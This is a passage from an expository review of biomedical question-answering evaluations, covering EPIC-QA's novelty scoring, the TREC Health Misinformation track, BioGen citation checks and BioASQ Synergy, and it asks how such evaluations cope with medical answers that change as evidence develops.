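The organisers ran the evaluation twice. The preliminary cycle reused TREC-COVID topics and was mainly meant to produce training data. The primary cycle used new questions and a later release of CORD-19.

| | Preliminary cycle | Primary cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | 45, of which assessors judged 21 | 30, all judged |
| Public questions | 42, of which assessors judged 17 or 18 | 30, all judged |
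| CORD-19 release | 19 June 2020 | 22 October 2020 |
| Expert runs | 17 from eight teams | 16 from seven teams |
| Public runs | 10 from six teams | 12 from five teams |

The count of 17 or 18 reflects a disagreement between the two EPIC-QA papers.

In the preliminary cycle, teams could use TREC-COVID's relevance judgments to choose which papers to search for answers, but the judgments did not help the team ixa, from the University of the Basque Country. Its answer-finding model scored 0.338 on papers that TREC-COVID's assessors had judged relevant and 0.341 on papers from the team's own search engine. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that a relevant paper may contain no passage that a system can extract as an answer.

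Seventeen medical indexers at the National Library of Medicine, with five to thirty years' experience, judged the answers. For each question, the organisers pooled the top five passages from every expert run, or the top eight from every public run, which gave the indexers about 45 to 60 paragraphs or sections to read.

The indexers worked in two stages. In the first, they read the pooled texts, ran their own searches of the collection and listed the nuggets that answered the question. A nugget had to be specific enough for an assessor to decide whether a given sentence contained it. For "What is the origin of COVID-19?", possible nuggets include bats, Malayan pangolins and Guangdong province. The indexers only had to find the nuggets they considered important.

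In the second stage, the list of nuggets was final, and the indexers went through the same texts to mark which nuggets each sentence contained. One sentence reported that pangolins illegally imported into Guangdong carried coronaviruses similar to the one that causes COVID-19. It could earn credit for both the pangolins and the province.

A label as short as "Malayan pangolins" names a possible source of the virus but not whether a sentence proposes it or rules it out. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a sentence ruling out pangolins contains that nugget.

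A question about paused vaccine trials shows what the rule meant in practice. One sentence in the collection reports that the organisers of the WHO's Solidarity trial paused its hydroxychloroquine arm after a recent publication on the drug's lack of safety and efficacy. The indexers marked six nuggets in this sentence, including "lack of benefit" and "patient safety". Hydroxychloroquine is not a vaccine, so the sentence does not strictly answer the question. The publication was almost certainly the *Lancet*'s Surgisphere study, which was retracted months before the October release of CORD-19. The sentence still gives the correct reason for the pause, but a reader who took "lack of benefit" as a finding would be relying on a retracted paper, and the key contains no warning of this.

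### The novelty score

The organisers did not want systems to fill their lists with the most common answer, so they gave credit only for nuggets that had not appeared higher in the list. The novelty score of one passage is

NS = n(n + 1) / (n + s)

where n is the number of new nuggets in the passage and s is its number of sentences. If the passage is a single sentence, the formula reduces to n, so each new nugget earns one point. Longer passages earn less for the same content:

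| New nuggets (n) | Sentences (s) | NS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 2 / 2 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 × 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 × 3 / 3 = 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.50 |
| 0 | any | 0 |

This is the Exact variant, which counts every sentence. Two other variants, Partial and Relaxed, ignore some sentences, but the two EPIC-QA papers swap those two names, so all EPIC-QA scores given here are Exact scores.

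As in NDCG, a discount reduces the value of passages further down the list. The total for a ranking, with NS(r) for the score of the passage at rank r, is

DNS = sum of NS(r) / log₂(r + 1) over all ranks r

The final score, NDNS, divides this total by the total for an ideal ranking of the passages in the collection. Finding the ideal ranking exactly would take too long, so the organisers' program approximated it by building rankings step by step and keeping only the ten best partial rankings at each step.

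Suppose the answer key for a question about a drug contains two nuggets, "it reduces deaths" and "it does not reduce deaths", and only the second is correct. System X returns two sentences, the first making the false claim and the second the correct one. System Y returns two sentences from different papers, both making the correct claim.

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Total before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
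| System X | "it reduces deaths": 1 / 1 = 1.00 | "it does not": 1 / 1.58 = 0.63 | 1.63 |
| System Y | "it does not": 1 / 1 = 1.00 | "it does not", again: 0 | 1.00 |

X scores 63% more than Y even though its first answer is false. Swapping X's two sentences would not change its score.

X still scores higher than Y after normalisation, but both scores depend on what else is in the collection. If X's list is the best one possible, X scores 1.00 and Y scores 0.61. But the collection may also contain a sentence such as "Early studies reported fewer deaths, but a large trial found no effect." That sentence contains both nuggets, so it would earn 2 points. X's score would then fall to 0.82 and Y's to 0.50. A sentence that reports the conflict therefore earns the most points, and it is usually more useful to a reader than two flat claims that contradict each other.

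### What the teams achieved

In the primary cycle, HLTRI at the University of Texas at Dallas had the highest score on experts' questions, 0.371, and the University of Waterloo's h2oloo team had the highest on the public's questions, 0.368. HLTRI's best score on the public's questions was 0.317, which supports Goodwin and colleagues' view that systems need to treat experts and the public differently.

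A score of 0.371 means the system's list was worth about 37% as much as the ideal list. The score does not measure how many of the nuggets the system found were true.

The h2oloo team's expert runs give a rough idea of how much varying the answers helped. In two of them, the team moved a passage down the list if it resembled passages ranked above it. Those runs scored 0.339 and 0.341, while the team's run without that step scored 0.329. The gain is small, but it is in the direction one would expect given the measure.

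Goodwin and colleagues write that teams generally did better in the primary cycle than in the preliminary one. The best expert score rose from 0.341 to 0.371, but the best score on the public's questions fell from 0.475 to 0.368. As with the TREC-COVID rounds, neither difference is good evidence of progress or decline.

### When a contradictory list deserves credit

System X is better than System Y for someone who wants to know what people are claiming. A health agency preparing to correct rumours has to find the false answers as well as the true ones, and so does a researcher who wants to know how divided opinion on a treatment is. While a question is still open, as many were in spring 2020, a list of the competing answers may be the best anyone can give.

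Like TREC-COVID's relevance labels, this kind of answer key stays valid when the evidence changes. New documents might add nuggets, but they would not invalidate old ones.

For a patient deciding whether to take a drug, the same scoring is a serious fault. System X would give the patient a false answer first and a true one second, with no indication of which to believe. The novelty score also gives no credit for replication, because it counts a second trial with the same finding as a repeat. System Y's two sentences might come from independent trials, and agreement between trials is one of the main reasons to trust a medical finding.

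An evaluator could fix part of this without marking the sentences again. A medical expert would record whether the evidence at the as-of date supported each nugget, and only supported nuggets would count. X would then score 0.63 and Y would still score 1.00, so their ranking would reverse. The key already lists the nuggets, so the expert would assess only a short list for each question instead of every sentence.

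Even then, a system that followed one correct answer with ten false ones would not lose any points. An evaluator has to score false answers separately to penalise them.

### Answers fixed in advance

The TREC Health Misinformation track kept separate scores for helpful and harmful results. It tested search engines on news articles published between 1 January and 30 April 2020 and taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The track officially had 50 topics, but *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) counts 49 because one appeared twice.

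The topics were questions about whether a treatment could cause, prevent, worsen, cure or help COVID-19. One example in NIST's *Proceedings* (2020) is "Can gargling salt water prevent COVID-19?" Each topic had a fixed answer of "yes" or "no" and a link to the web page the topic writer used as evidence.

The TREC Health Misinformation Track (2020) guidelines describe the answer as the topic writer's best understanding of medical consensus at the time. Participants had to treat it as correct even if they knew of current evidence against it. This gave every team the same target and avoided medical arguments during an evaluation of search engines.

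The organisers also let systems use the fixed answer when they searched, so the track tested whether a search engine that already had the correct answer could rank documents that agreed with it higher. EPIC-QA tested whether a system could find all the answers in the documents. Neither evaluation tested whether a system could identify the true answer.

### Judging what a document claims

NIST's assessors saw only the question. The TREC Health Misinformation Track's *TREC 2020 Health Misinformation Track Assessing Guidelines* (2020) told them to make up to three judgments about each document:

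| Judgment | What the assessor decided |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | Would someone searching for the answer find the document useful, even if it is wrong? |
| Answer | Does the document give a definite "yes", a definite "no" or neither? |
| Credibility | Does the document come from a trustworthy source, with support for what it claims? |

Assessors judged a document's answer and credibility only if they had found the document useful. They recorded the answer the document gave, regardless of their own beliefs. The organisers wanted usefulness judged separately from correctness because misinformation causes harm when readers mistake it for useful information.

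In *Dataset Questions* (Chatzigianellis, 2020), a thread on the track's mailing list, the organiser Mark Smucker explained that correctness, which nobody judged directly, was a simple computation. The guidelines give the example topic "Can ibuprofen worsen COVID-19?", with the fixed answer "no". An article that claims ibuprofen makes the disease worse is therefore incorrect, one that denies it is correct, and one that gives no definite answer is neither.

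This design makes an outdated answer easy to correct. If later evidence changed an answer from "no" to "yes", the evaluator could change that one word and recompute the correctness of every document without consulting an assessor. If assessors had instead marked each document as right or wrong, someone would have to reread them all.

Recomputing the file would not fully fix the problem, because the credibility judgments depend partly on what the assessors believed in 2020. Their instructions gave a claim that contradicts well-known medical consensus as an example of something not credible. An article that contradicted the consensus but later turned out to be right could therefore become "correct" in the recomputed file and still be marked "not credible".

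### Scores for helpful and harmful results

One of the track's two tasks was to find all the misinformation on a topic, meaning every document that supported the wrong answer. The main measure was R-precision. If assessors identified R such documents for a topic, R-precision is the share of a system's first R results that are among them. The University of Copenhagen's best run scored 0.130, and the median over all runs was 0.098. Charles Clarke, another of the organisers, had warned on the mailing list that documents with a wrong answer would be especially hard to find for some topics.

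The other task asked systems to rank helpful documents, which were useful, correct and credible, above harmful ones, which were useful but incorrect. The organisers scored each run twice with a measure called compatibility, which measures how closely a run matches a reference ranking and gives most weight to the top ranks. The helpful score compared the run with an ideal ranking of helpful documents, and the harmful score compared it with the worst possible ranking. A higher score meant a closer match.

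Chaves Lima and colleagues started from an ordinary keyword search and reordered its top 200 results in different ways:

| Ranking | Helpful score (higher is better) | Harmful score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with added query terms | 0.407 | 0.145 |
| Reordered by estimated credibility | 0.339 | 0.083 |
| Reordered by agreement with the fixed answer | 0.387 | 0.109 |
| Median of all teams' runs | 0.334 | 0.075 |

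Reordering results by agreement with the answer cut the harmful score by about a quarter and the helpful score by only 5%. Reordering by credibility removed more harmful results but also lowered the helpful score by 17%. This team estimated credibility from features such as a site's popularity and how easy its text was to read, so, unsurprisingly, some correct articles dropped too.

The two scores have to be read together, because a search engine that returned nothing would have a perfect harmful score. The median run had both a lower harmful score and a lower helpful score than any of Copenhagen's runs.

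### Did later evidence overturn any of the fixed answers?

The ibuprofen example shows that the track judged old documents by newer evidence. The organisers note that people had at one point suggested ibuprofen might worsen COVID-19. They released the questions in the middle of the year, so an April article that accurately reported the early concern would count as misinformation. That is the right standard for a search engine used in August, which is the kind of use the organisers had in mind.

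The example also shows that one-word answers can be ambiguous. Under the topic's description, documents should explain that there is no scientific evidence for the concern, so "no" could mean either that good studies had found no effect or that nobody had found evidence of one. New research is much more likely to overturn the second kind of "no". In May 2020, a topic writer following the same approach would probably have answered "no" to "Can dexamethasone help COVID-19?", and the RECOVERY trial would have overturned that answer in June. A third option, "unknown", would have separated the two cases.

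It is not established whether any of the 49 actual answers is out of date, but later use of the questions offers some indirect evidence. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) tested seven language models and four search engines on the 2020 questions. They marked the results against the original answers, which they did not check against later evidence. Most of the models did very well, and there were only two questions out of 50 (4%) that every model got wrong under both of the prompts used for the error analysis.

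Models trained on later evidence should disagree with the key wherever that evidence plainly reversed an answer, so those two questions are the first place to look. One of them appears to be "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?", for which the fixed answer is "yes" because bleach disinfects surfaces. Models answered "no" and warned against swallowing it. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues call this a misreading and find it hard to imagine a person making the same mistake. That seems too harsh, because the track's own template describes the first item in each question as a treatment, and bleach does not prevent COVID-19 when used as a treatment for people. The disagreement here comes from an ambiguous question rather than from new evidence.

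That leaves at most one question on which all seven models' answers differed from the key, which suggests that few answers have been clearly reversed. But this evidence is weak, because some of the models were old even in 2024, and a question was left off the list if even one model still gave the original answer. The questions had also been public since 2020, so the models may have learned the expected answers from their training data.

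On the same two questions, an average of only 6% of the search engines' first ten results gave the expected answer, compared with 53% across all the 2020 questions. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies less with the models than with the questions. It could equally lie with the expected answers, because if those were outdated, both the models' answers and the web pages would differ from them.

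A proper check would take little work. NIST's *2020 Health Misinformation Track* (2021) page provides the topics, judgments and scoring scripts in one file. A medical reviewer could compare each fixed answer with current evidence, correct any that have changed and rerun the scripts. The pools probably contain documents on both sides of many questions, because one of the original tasks was to find documents that contradicted the fixed answers.

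### Citations that support or contradict an answer

A more recent alternative to a fixed answer is to check each sentence of an answer against the research it cites, as the organisers of BioGen, a TREC track on biomedical answers with references, did in 2025. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes two tasks, both using a fixed collection of 26.8 million PubMed abstracts up to about the end of 2024.

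In the first task, a system received a question, one sentence from an answer and a slightly outdated list of papers supporting that sentence. It had to find more abstracts that supported the sentence and any that contradicted it. For example, one question was how to lower cortisol, a stress hormone, and the sentence to check was that meditation, relaxation or an hour with dogs could do so.

Experts read 244 abstracts for ten of the 40 questions and labelled each one as supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant. Strict precision counted only full support as correct, while relaxed precision also counted partial support. Full recall was easy to get, since a system only had to find one suitable abstract per sentence among those the experts had judged.

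Systems were much better at finding supporting abstracts than contradicting ones. The best relaxed precision for supporting abstracts was 68.3%. For contradicting abstracts, the best precision was 8.3% and the best recall was 10%, both from the organisers' baseline. Contradictions may have been rare, which would hold these scores down however good the systems were. Newer models may also do better. Still, a system that cannot find contradicting papers will probably struggle to detect when newer evidence has superseded an answer.

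The second task was to write an answer of at most 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence. The 30 questions came from requests the public had sent to the National Library of Medicine. Experts found most of the answers acceptable, meaning they answered the question at least partially. The citations were far less consistent. Among the 17 runs that experts assessed completely, the share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 23% to 92%, and the share that contradicted it ranged from 1% to 7%.

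An answer can be acceptable even when its sources do not support it. One run from the uniud team gave acceptable answers to 97% of the questions, but only 29% of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. EPIC-QA had the opposite problem, because a passage could come straight from a paper and still be false.

Gupta and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3.3, label the citations. They report that its results followed similar trends to the experts' and leave a detailed comparison for later. But the levels were often far apart:

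| Run | Measure | Experts | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniud, run 1 | Citations that support the sentence | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| Organisers' baseline | Citations that support the sentence | 45.0% | 77.8% |
| hltcoe-rerank, "searcher" run | Citations that contradict the sentence | 6.5% | 0.5% |

An automatic judge this lenient could still help rank systems, but it should not be the only safeguard against answers that cite evidence against their own claims.

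Even with expert labels, someone has to weigh the abstracts when they disagree about a claim. The organisers' sample answer about enlarged tonsils shows a good way to report the result. It states that most studies link enlarged tonsils or adenoids to misaligned teeth, adds that another study found tonsil size was not a risk factor, and cites both sides. EPIC-QA's novelty score would have given the two findings equal credit, whereas the word "most" gives a patient some idea of which has more evidence.

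## How can a question be evaluated before it has a settled answer?

An evaluator who prepares the answer key in advance has to leave out questions that nobody can answer yet, and early in an epidemic those are often the most important ones. BioASQ, a yearly series of contests for biomedical search and question answering systems, began in 2012 with questions that could already be answered. In its main contest, Task B, experts write questions with widely accepted answers and prepare the answers themselves. In December 2020 the organisers added Synergy, in which experts ask questions that may have no answer yet. Systems search for evidence in repeated rounds, and they start answering a question only after the expert who asked it decides there is enough.

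### The life of a question

Krithara and colleagues give "What are the available vaccines for COVID-19?" as an example of a question whose answer changed radically while Synergy was running. An expert might start with a simpler question, "Are there any COVID-19 vaccines?"

When the organisers release the question, nobody knows whether the literature can answer it, so systems return only evidence. Each system sends up to ten papers and up to ten snippets (short passages from the papers' titles or abstracts). The expert reads what the systems found and marks the relevant items as "golden". Before the next round, the organisers share these marks with all teams, without revealing which system found each item.

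If the expert thinks the golden papers are sufficient, they mark the question "ready to answer". Otherwise the question returns in the next round, when the systems can search a newer release of the literature. The "ready to answer" label means that an answer is possible, though it may still change later.

Once a question is ready, systems can send two kinds of answer along with any new evidence. The "exact" answer depends on the type of question. It is "yes" or "no" for a yes/no question, up to five names in order of confidence for a "factoid" question, and a list of names for a list question. The "ideal" answer is a paragraph of at most 200 words, which systems can write for every type of question, including "summary" questions that have no exact answer. The expert reads the answers and accepts any that are good enough. What happens next depends on what the expert thinks of them:

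| The expert's view | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| No answer is good enough | It stays open, and systems try again |
| An answer is good, but new evidence may change it | It stays open for updates |
| An answer is complete and unlikely to change | The expert closes it |
| The answers suggest a better question | The expert creates a new version |

In later editions, experts could also close a question because it no longer interested them.

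A new version begins as a copy of the old question that keeps the golden papers and snippets but not the answers. The expert can then change its wording and type. For example, "Are there any COVID-19 vaccines?" could become "What are the available vaccines for COVID-19?" After regulators had authorised the first vaccine, the answer to the yes/no question stayed "yes", but the list of vaccines kept growing. Experts created 14 new versions in the first three editions. One expert asked in May 2021 for the rate of mother-to-child transmission of COVID-19, and in December asked instead whether COVID-19 in the mother affects the newborn.

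### Old papers earn nothing, but old answers still count

Synergy uses residual scoring for evidence, so a system gets no credit for resubmitting a paper or snippet that an expert has already judged for that question. This rule does not apply to answers, which must be complete every time, including any parts the expert has already accepted. BioASQ's *Task Synergy* guidelines explain that the correct answer may change between rounds as new papers appear, and that identifying these changes is part of the challenge.

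The question "What are the complications of COVID-19 Nasopharyngeal Swab Test?" shows why the rules differ. In mid-2021, during the last two rounds of the second edition, systems identified six complications. In the third edition they found two more, asystole (when the heart stops beating) and syncope (fainting).

BioASQ scores lists with F1, which combines precision (the share of the submitted items that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that the system submitted):

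F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the answer key now contains all eight complications, and three systems submit different lists:

| List submitted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six old complications | 6/6 | 6/8 | 0.86 |
| Only the two new ones | 2/2 | 2/8 | 0.40 |
| All eight | 8/8 | 8/8 | 1.00 |

If the evaluator removed old answers the way Synergy removes old papers, the second system would get full marks and the first would get none, which would make no sense to a doctor who wants to know all the complications.

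Under this rule, however, a system could score 0.86 by copying the six old complications from the published feedback. When an answer only gains items, the score is therefore a poor measure of whether a system noticed the change. An evaluator could measure that by also reporting recall on the new items alone, which would be zero for a system that copied only the old ones. The problem is smaller when an answer reverses, because a system that copies an old "yes" after the key has changed to "no" scores zero on that question.

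### Can a paper's relevance change?

Krithara and colleagues justify the rule for papers by arguing that a document's relevance to a question cannot change over time. The TREC-COVID organisers did not assume this, and their assessors rejudged papers whose text had changed.

The premise was safer in Synergy because systems could use only titles and abstracts, so a paper gaining full text made no difference. Almeida and Matos (2021), in *BioASQ Synergy: A strong and simple baseline rooted in relevance feedback*, add that the first edition considered only papers with a title, an abstract and a PubMed number. This rule excluded about 60% of CORD-19, probably including most of the preprints. It also kept experts from judging a paper without an abstract and then missing an abstract added later.

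An abstract can still change, for instance to include a trial's results. If the expert has already judged the paper, a system gets no credit for returning it, as in TREC-COVID's fourth round. But Synergy's rule for answers partly makes up for this, because the system can still use the new results in its answer and the expert can accept that answer.

New versions of questions are a harder case because a paper relevant to the old version may not help answer the new one. A paper from early 2020 reporting that no vaccine existed would be relevant to "Are there any COVID-19 vaccines?" If the new version asked which vaccines are available, that paper would be useless, but it would still count as golden.

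The premise also holds only if "relevant" means what it does in TREC-COVID, that a paper addresses the question, whether or not its finding still stands. The feedback files list only each paper's number and whether the expert marked it golden, so teams cannot use them to tell a current finding from an outdated or retracted one.

### The first three editions

The first three editions, all on COVID-19, had four rounds each, two weeks apart. Every round used a new release of CORD-19.

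| Edition | Experts | Questions in first round | Questions in last round | Ready to answer in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to January 2021 | 11 | 108 | 113 | 86 |
| May to June 2021 | 9 | 95 | 63 | 33 |
| December 2021 to January 2022 | 7 | 72 | 64 | 47 |

Over the 12 rounds, 14 experts asked 256 different questions, and 15 teams entered 50 systems. The experts were doctors and researchers from hospitals, research centres and companies. They could ask anything about COVID-19 or borrow a TREC-COVID topic, but no more than two experts could use the same topic.

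Questions that became ready took an average of 2.2 rounds. Experts closed only about 12% of questions after the first satisfactory ideal answer, and kept most of the others open for new evidence. The longest-running question was how the virus disrupts hemostasis, the process that stops bleeding. An expert posed it in December 2020, but there was not enough evidence to answer it until May 2021. The expert accepted six ideal answers in that round and another 24 by January 2022.

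It is unclear how many questions became ready in total. Krithara and colleagues report 56% of the 256, or about 143, in one place and 196 in another. They also report different figures for questions with a satisfactory ideal answer, 30% alongside the first figure and 97 questions alongside the second. Either pair of figures implies that systems satisfied the expert on only about half of the ready questions.

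More rounds did not help the systems much with writing answers. About 97% of the questions that ever received a satisfactory ideal answer received it in the round when they became ready. If the systems failed at the first attempt, they rarely succeeded later, even with the experts' feedback.

Feedback was more useful for finding papers. In the first edition, Almeida and Matos, of the University of Aveiro, added up to 75 characteristic words from each question's golden snippets to the query and ran an ordinary keyword search. Their best run in round 2 had a mean average precision of 0.326, compared with a median of 0.285 and a top score of 0.407. The team came second in two of the three rounds that had feedback and third in the other. Reordering the results with a neural network made them worse in the two rounds where the team came second.

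Across all three editions, the best score for finding papers ranged from about 0.15 to 0.5. It jumped at the start of the second and third editions and then dropped steeply. Krithara and colleagues attribute this mostly to the papers that CORD-19 had gained in the months between editions. Residual scoring would produce such drops.

### High marks and a cooler questionnaire

The experts marked each ideal answer on four criteria: readability, recall (whether it includes the necessary information), precision (whether it leaves out irrelevant information) and repetition. Krithara and colleagues conclude from the best systems' marks that the experts "seem to be very satisfied" with the ideal answers.

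The experts were less enthusiastic in a questionnaire. It drew 18 responses because some of the 14 experts completed it twice. Most rated the systems good or very good at finding papers and snippets and at giving exact answers, but they were less satisfied with the ideal answers. About half found Synergy useful as a time-saving first step in an unfamiliar area. Two-thirds considered the systems satisfactory for a first search, and often better than they had expected.

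Krithara and colleagues explain that the marks they report are for the best systems, whereas the experts had to read the answers from all of them. This explanation for the difference is convincing, and it matters to anyone choosing a system from published scores. An expert who reads ten mediocre answers to find one good one may not save any time.

About half of the experts noticed that answers improved over time, but only about 20% saw an important improvement during the rounds. Most of the relevant evidence often arrived in the first round, which left less room for later improvement. Even so, all the experts said they were interested in using Synergy in their daily research, and they rated the overall experience 4 out of 5 on average. They had volunteered their own questions and time, so they were a favourable group to ask.

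### Who decides what is correct?

In Synergy, experts choose answers only from those that systems submit, so the answer key cannot contain anything that every system missed. A list of six swab complications could have scored a perfect 1.0 in mid-2021 even if the literature already described eight. Krithara and colleagues do not say whether the two later complications came from new papers or from better searches of old ones.

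The "ready" label has the same weakness. A question may be not ready because the evidence does not exist or because the systems failed to find it, so the share of questions that become ready depends on both the state of medical knowledge and the quality of the systems.

Standards also differ between experts, as Krithara and colleagues acknowledge. Each expert asks their own questions and decides what counts as a satisfactory answer, so one may close a question that another would have kept open. Under the BioASQ guidelines, a question that two experts ask in the same round appears twice, with different numbers, because the experts may give different feedback on the same response. Comparing these pairs would be an easy way to measure how much the experts disagree.

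For these reasons, Krithara and colleagues describe Synergy as a tool that gives experts access to the latest findings, not as an objective evaluation of systems. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues likewise say in *BioASQ at CLEF2026* that Synergy's primary goal is to help experts understand developing health topics, and that they apply the usual measures "for completeness". By that standard, the questionnaire is better evidence of success than the rankings. Among other things, the experts who answered it asked for information about the quality and reliability of the sources, which Synergy did not provide.

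Another limit is that the expert, not the system, decides when there is enough evidence, and systems cannot answer a question before then. Afterwards, a system that answers a yes/no question has to choose "yes" or "no". The feedback files leave the answer blank when an expert has not yet accepted one, but BioASQ does not allow systems to submit a blank. Synergy therefore tests whether a system can answer a question once a person has decided that an answer is possible, but not whether it can recognise that nobody knows, which a user without an expert at hand would need.

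One team's instructions to its language model show the effect of this rule. In *SINAI at BioASQ@CLEF 2025*, Dueñas-Romero, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025) told the model that if it could not infer an answer from the evidence, it should write "No answer provided" as the ideal answer and "no" as the exact answer. A "no" from this system could therefore mean either that studies had found no effect or that the system had found no useful studies.

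The team's own analysis also found errors in the other direction. When asked whether the drug cinpanemab is effective for early Parkinson's disease, the system answered "yes" because it inferred support from loosely related passages, although the correct answer was "no".

### From COVID-19 to any developing topic

After the first three editions, the organisers opened Synergy to any developing biomedical topic, and in 2023 they replaced CORD-19 with PubMed. The 2025 questions covered infectious, rare and genetic diseases, as well as women's and reproductive health. The 2026 topics included Cushing syndrome (a disorder of excess cortisol), responses to cancer treatment, and mental health.

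Each round still has its own snapshot, which in 2026 consisted of PubMed's annual baseline files plus all daily updates released up to a set date. BioASQ scheduled the four rounds for 12 and 26 January and 9 and 23 February, and gave teams 72 hours to respond each time, compared with eight to twelve days in TREC-COVID. The shorter deadline is closer to how people use a search engine, but it leaves little time to update a large index.

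The Spanish team's results show that an out-of-date index can make a search less effective. In the last round of 2025, Dueñas-Romero and colleagues entered one system with older PubMed files and two with files up to the latest permitted date. Searches found 8.2% of the relevant papers with the older files and 12.1% with the newer ones, and mean average precision rose from 0.044 to 0.082. All three systems were far below the round's top score of 0.47, so newer files did not make up for a weak search. Residual scoring probably made the older files look worse than they would for an ordinary user, because it excludes papers that experts had already judged, including many of the older relevant ones.

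### Results in 2025 and 2026

*Overview of BioASQ 2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) and *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) report these totals:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 74 | 66 |
| Questions kept open from earlier editions | 27 | 3 |
| Teams | 5 | 7 |
| Systems | 21 | 18 |
| Questions with enough evidence to answer | 59 (80%) | 64 (97%) |
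| Questions with a satisfactory ideal answer | 35 (47%) | 48 (73%) |

The systems did better in 2026 on both counts, but the two sets of questions were very different. More than a third of the 2025 questions were left over from earlier editions, and questions that stay open for a year may well be harder than average. *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) reports that only four experts asked and judged all the 2025 questions. A change in one person's standards could therefore also affect these percentages.

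The best scores in each round are no easier to compare:

| Round | Questions ready | Papers (MAP) | Factoid answers (MRR) | List answers (F1) | Yes/no answers (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, round 1 | 19 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 2025, round 2 | 33 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2025, round 3 | 49 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 2025, round 4 | 55 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
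| 2026, round 1 | 0 | 0.54 | – | – | – |
| 2026, round 2 | 42 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2026, round 3 | 55 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2026, round 4 | 47 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives a system 1 point for a question if the first correct name in its list is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on, then averages these scores over the questions. Macro F1 averages two F1 scores, one for questions whose answer is "yes" and one for those whose answer is "no". BioASQ adjusts average precision for its limit of ten papers per question, so its average precision scores for papers are not comparable with those from TREC-COVID.

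The most striking change is in the list scores, which never exceeded 0.35 in 2025 and never fell below 0.82 in 2026. Most of this jump is more likely to come from a few list questions that happened to suit the systems than from better systems. The 2026 Synergy edition had only 17 list questions, and not all of them were ready in every round. In Task B, where systems received papers chosen by experts, the best list scores showed no similar jump, averaging 0.57 in 2025 and about 0.50 in the preliminary results for 2026.

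The yes/no scores are also based on few questions. The last round of 2025 had only ten scored yes/no questions, and one mistake was enough to lower a system's macro F1 from 1.00 to 0.90.

Even the number of ready questions is uncertain for 2025. The organisers' fuller account of that year gives 43, 49, 51 and 51 for the four rounds, instead of 19, 33, 49 and 55. For the fuller account, the organisers counted the questions after the experts had assessed each round, which may explain some of the difference, but not why the last figure is 51 rather than 55.

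### What the best systems did

In 2025, experts gave high marks to the ideal answers from the best systems in each of the four rounds. BioASQ published the results for round 1, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA* (Panou, Dimopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports those for the other three. Marks run from 1 to 5, and a higher mark for repetition means less repetition.

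| Round | System | Readability | Recall | Precision | Repetition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dmiip2024 | 4.47 | 4.53 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.49 |
| 2 | Fleming-1 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| 3 | dmiip2024_1 | 4.57 | 4.61 | 4.43 | 4.57 | 4.55 |
| 4 | dmiip2024_1 | 4.47 | 4.53 | 4.24 | 4.49 | 4.43 |

For 24 of the 59 questions with enough evidence, none of the 21 systems gave an ideal answer that the expert accepted, even though the average mark was above 4. An answer can evidently be readable and mostly complete but still not good enough to accept. For someone who needs a reliable answer, the share of questions with an accepted one is more informative than the average mark.

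The dmiip systems led three of the four rounds, but the organisers had no description of how those systems worked. Panou and colleagues, from the Alexander Fleming research centre in Greece, built the Fleming systems from several openly available language models. For yes/no questions, the systems combined the models' answers by vote. The team says that adding DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, notably improved the ideal answers.

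Dueñas-Romero and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from passages found by a search. Their system searched PubMed twice for each question, once with the full question and once with only its disease and chemical names. It then selected the 20 passages closest in meaning to the question and passed them to a small medical version of the Llama model. The model wrote the ideal answer first, then used a summary of its reasoning to produce the exact answer.

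The team's three systems also show a weakness of automatic scoring. BioASQ scores ideal answers with ROUGE, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with reference texts, including answers the experts have accepted. The system with the old PubMed files got the highest ROUGE score, but the experts gave their highest marks on all four criteria to one of the systems with up-to-date files. The differences were small, at most about 0.1 on the experts' scale, and the systems differed in their instructions as well as their files. Still, word overlap is a risky measure for questions like these, because a correct new answer may share fewer words with the accepted answers than an outdated one.

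By 2026, the teams were using similar methods. Some combined keyword search with a neural network that reorders the results by reading the question and each paper together. Others told language models to answer only from retrieved evidence, or tried different ways of wording and optimising those instructions.

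## Do language models give the current medical answer or an old one?

In TREC-COVID and EPIC-QA, the organisers fixed which papers a system could search, so they could judge its results against those papers. A large language model can answer a medical question without searching. It learned from text written over many years, in which old findings appear alongside the ones that replaced them. For hydroxychloroquine, that text probably includes the hopeful reports of March 2020, the RECOVERY trial and several years of argument about both.

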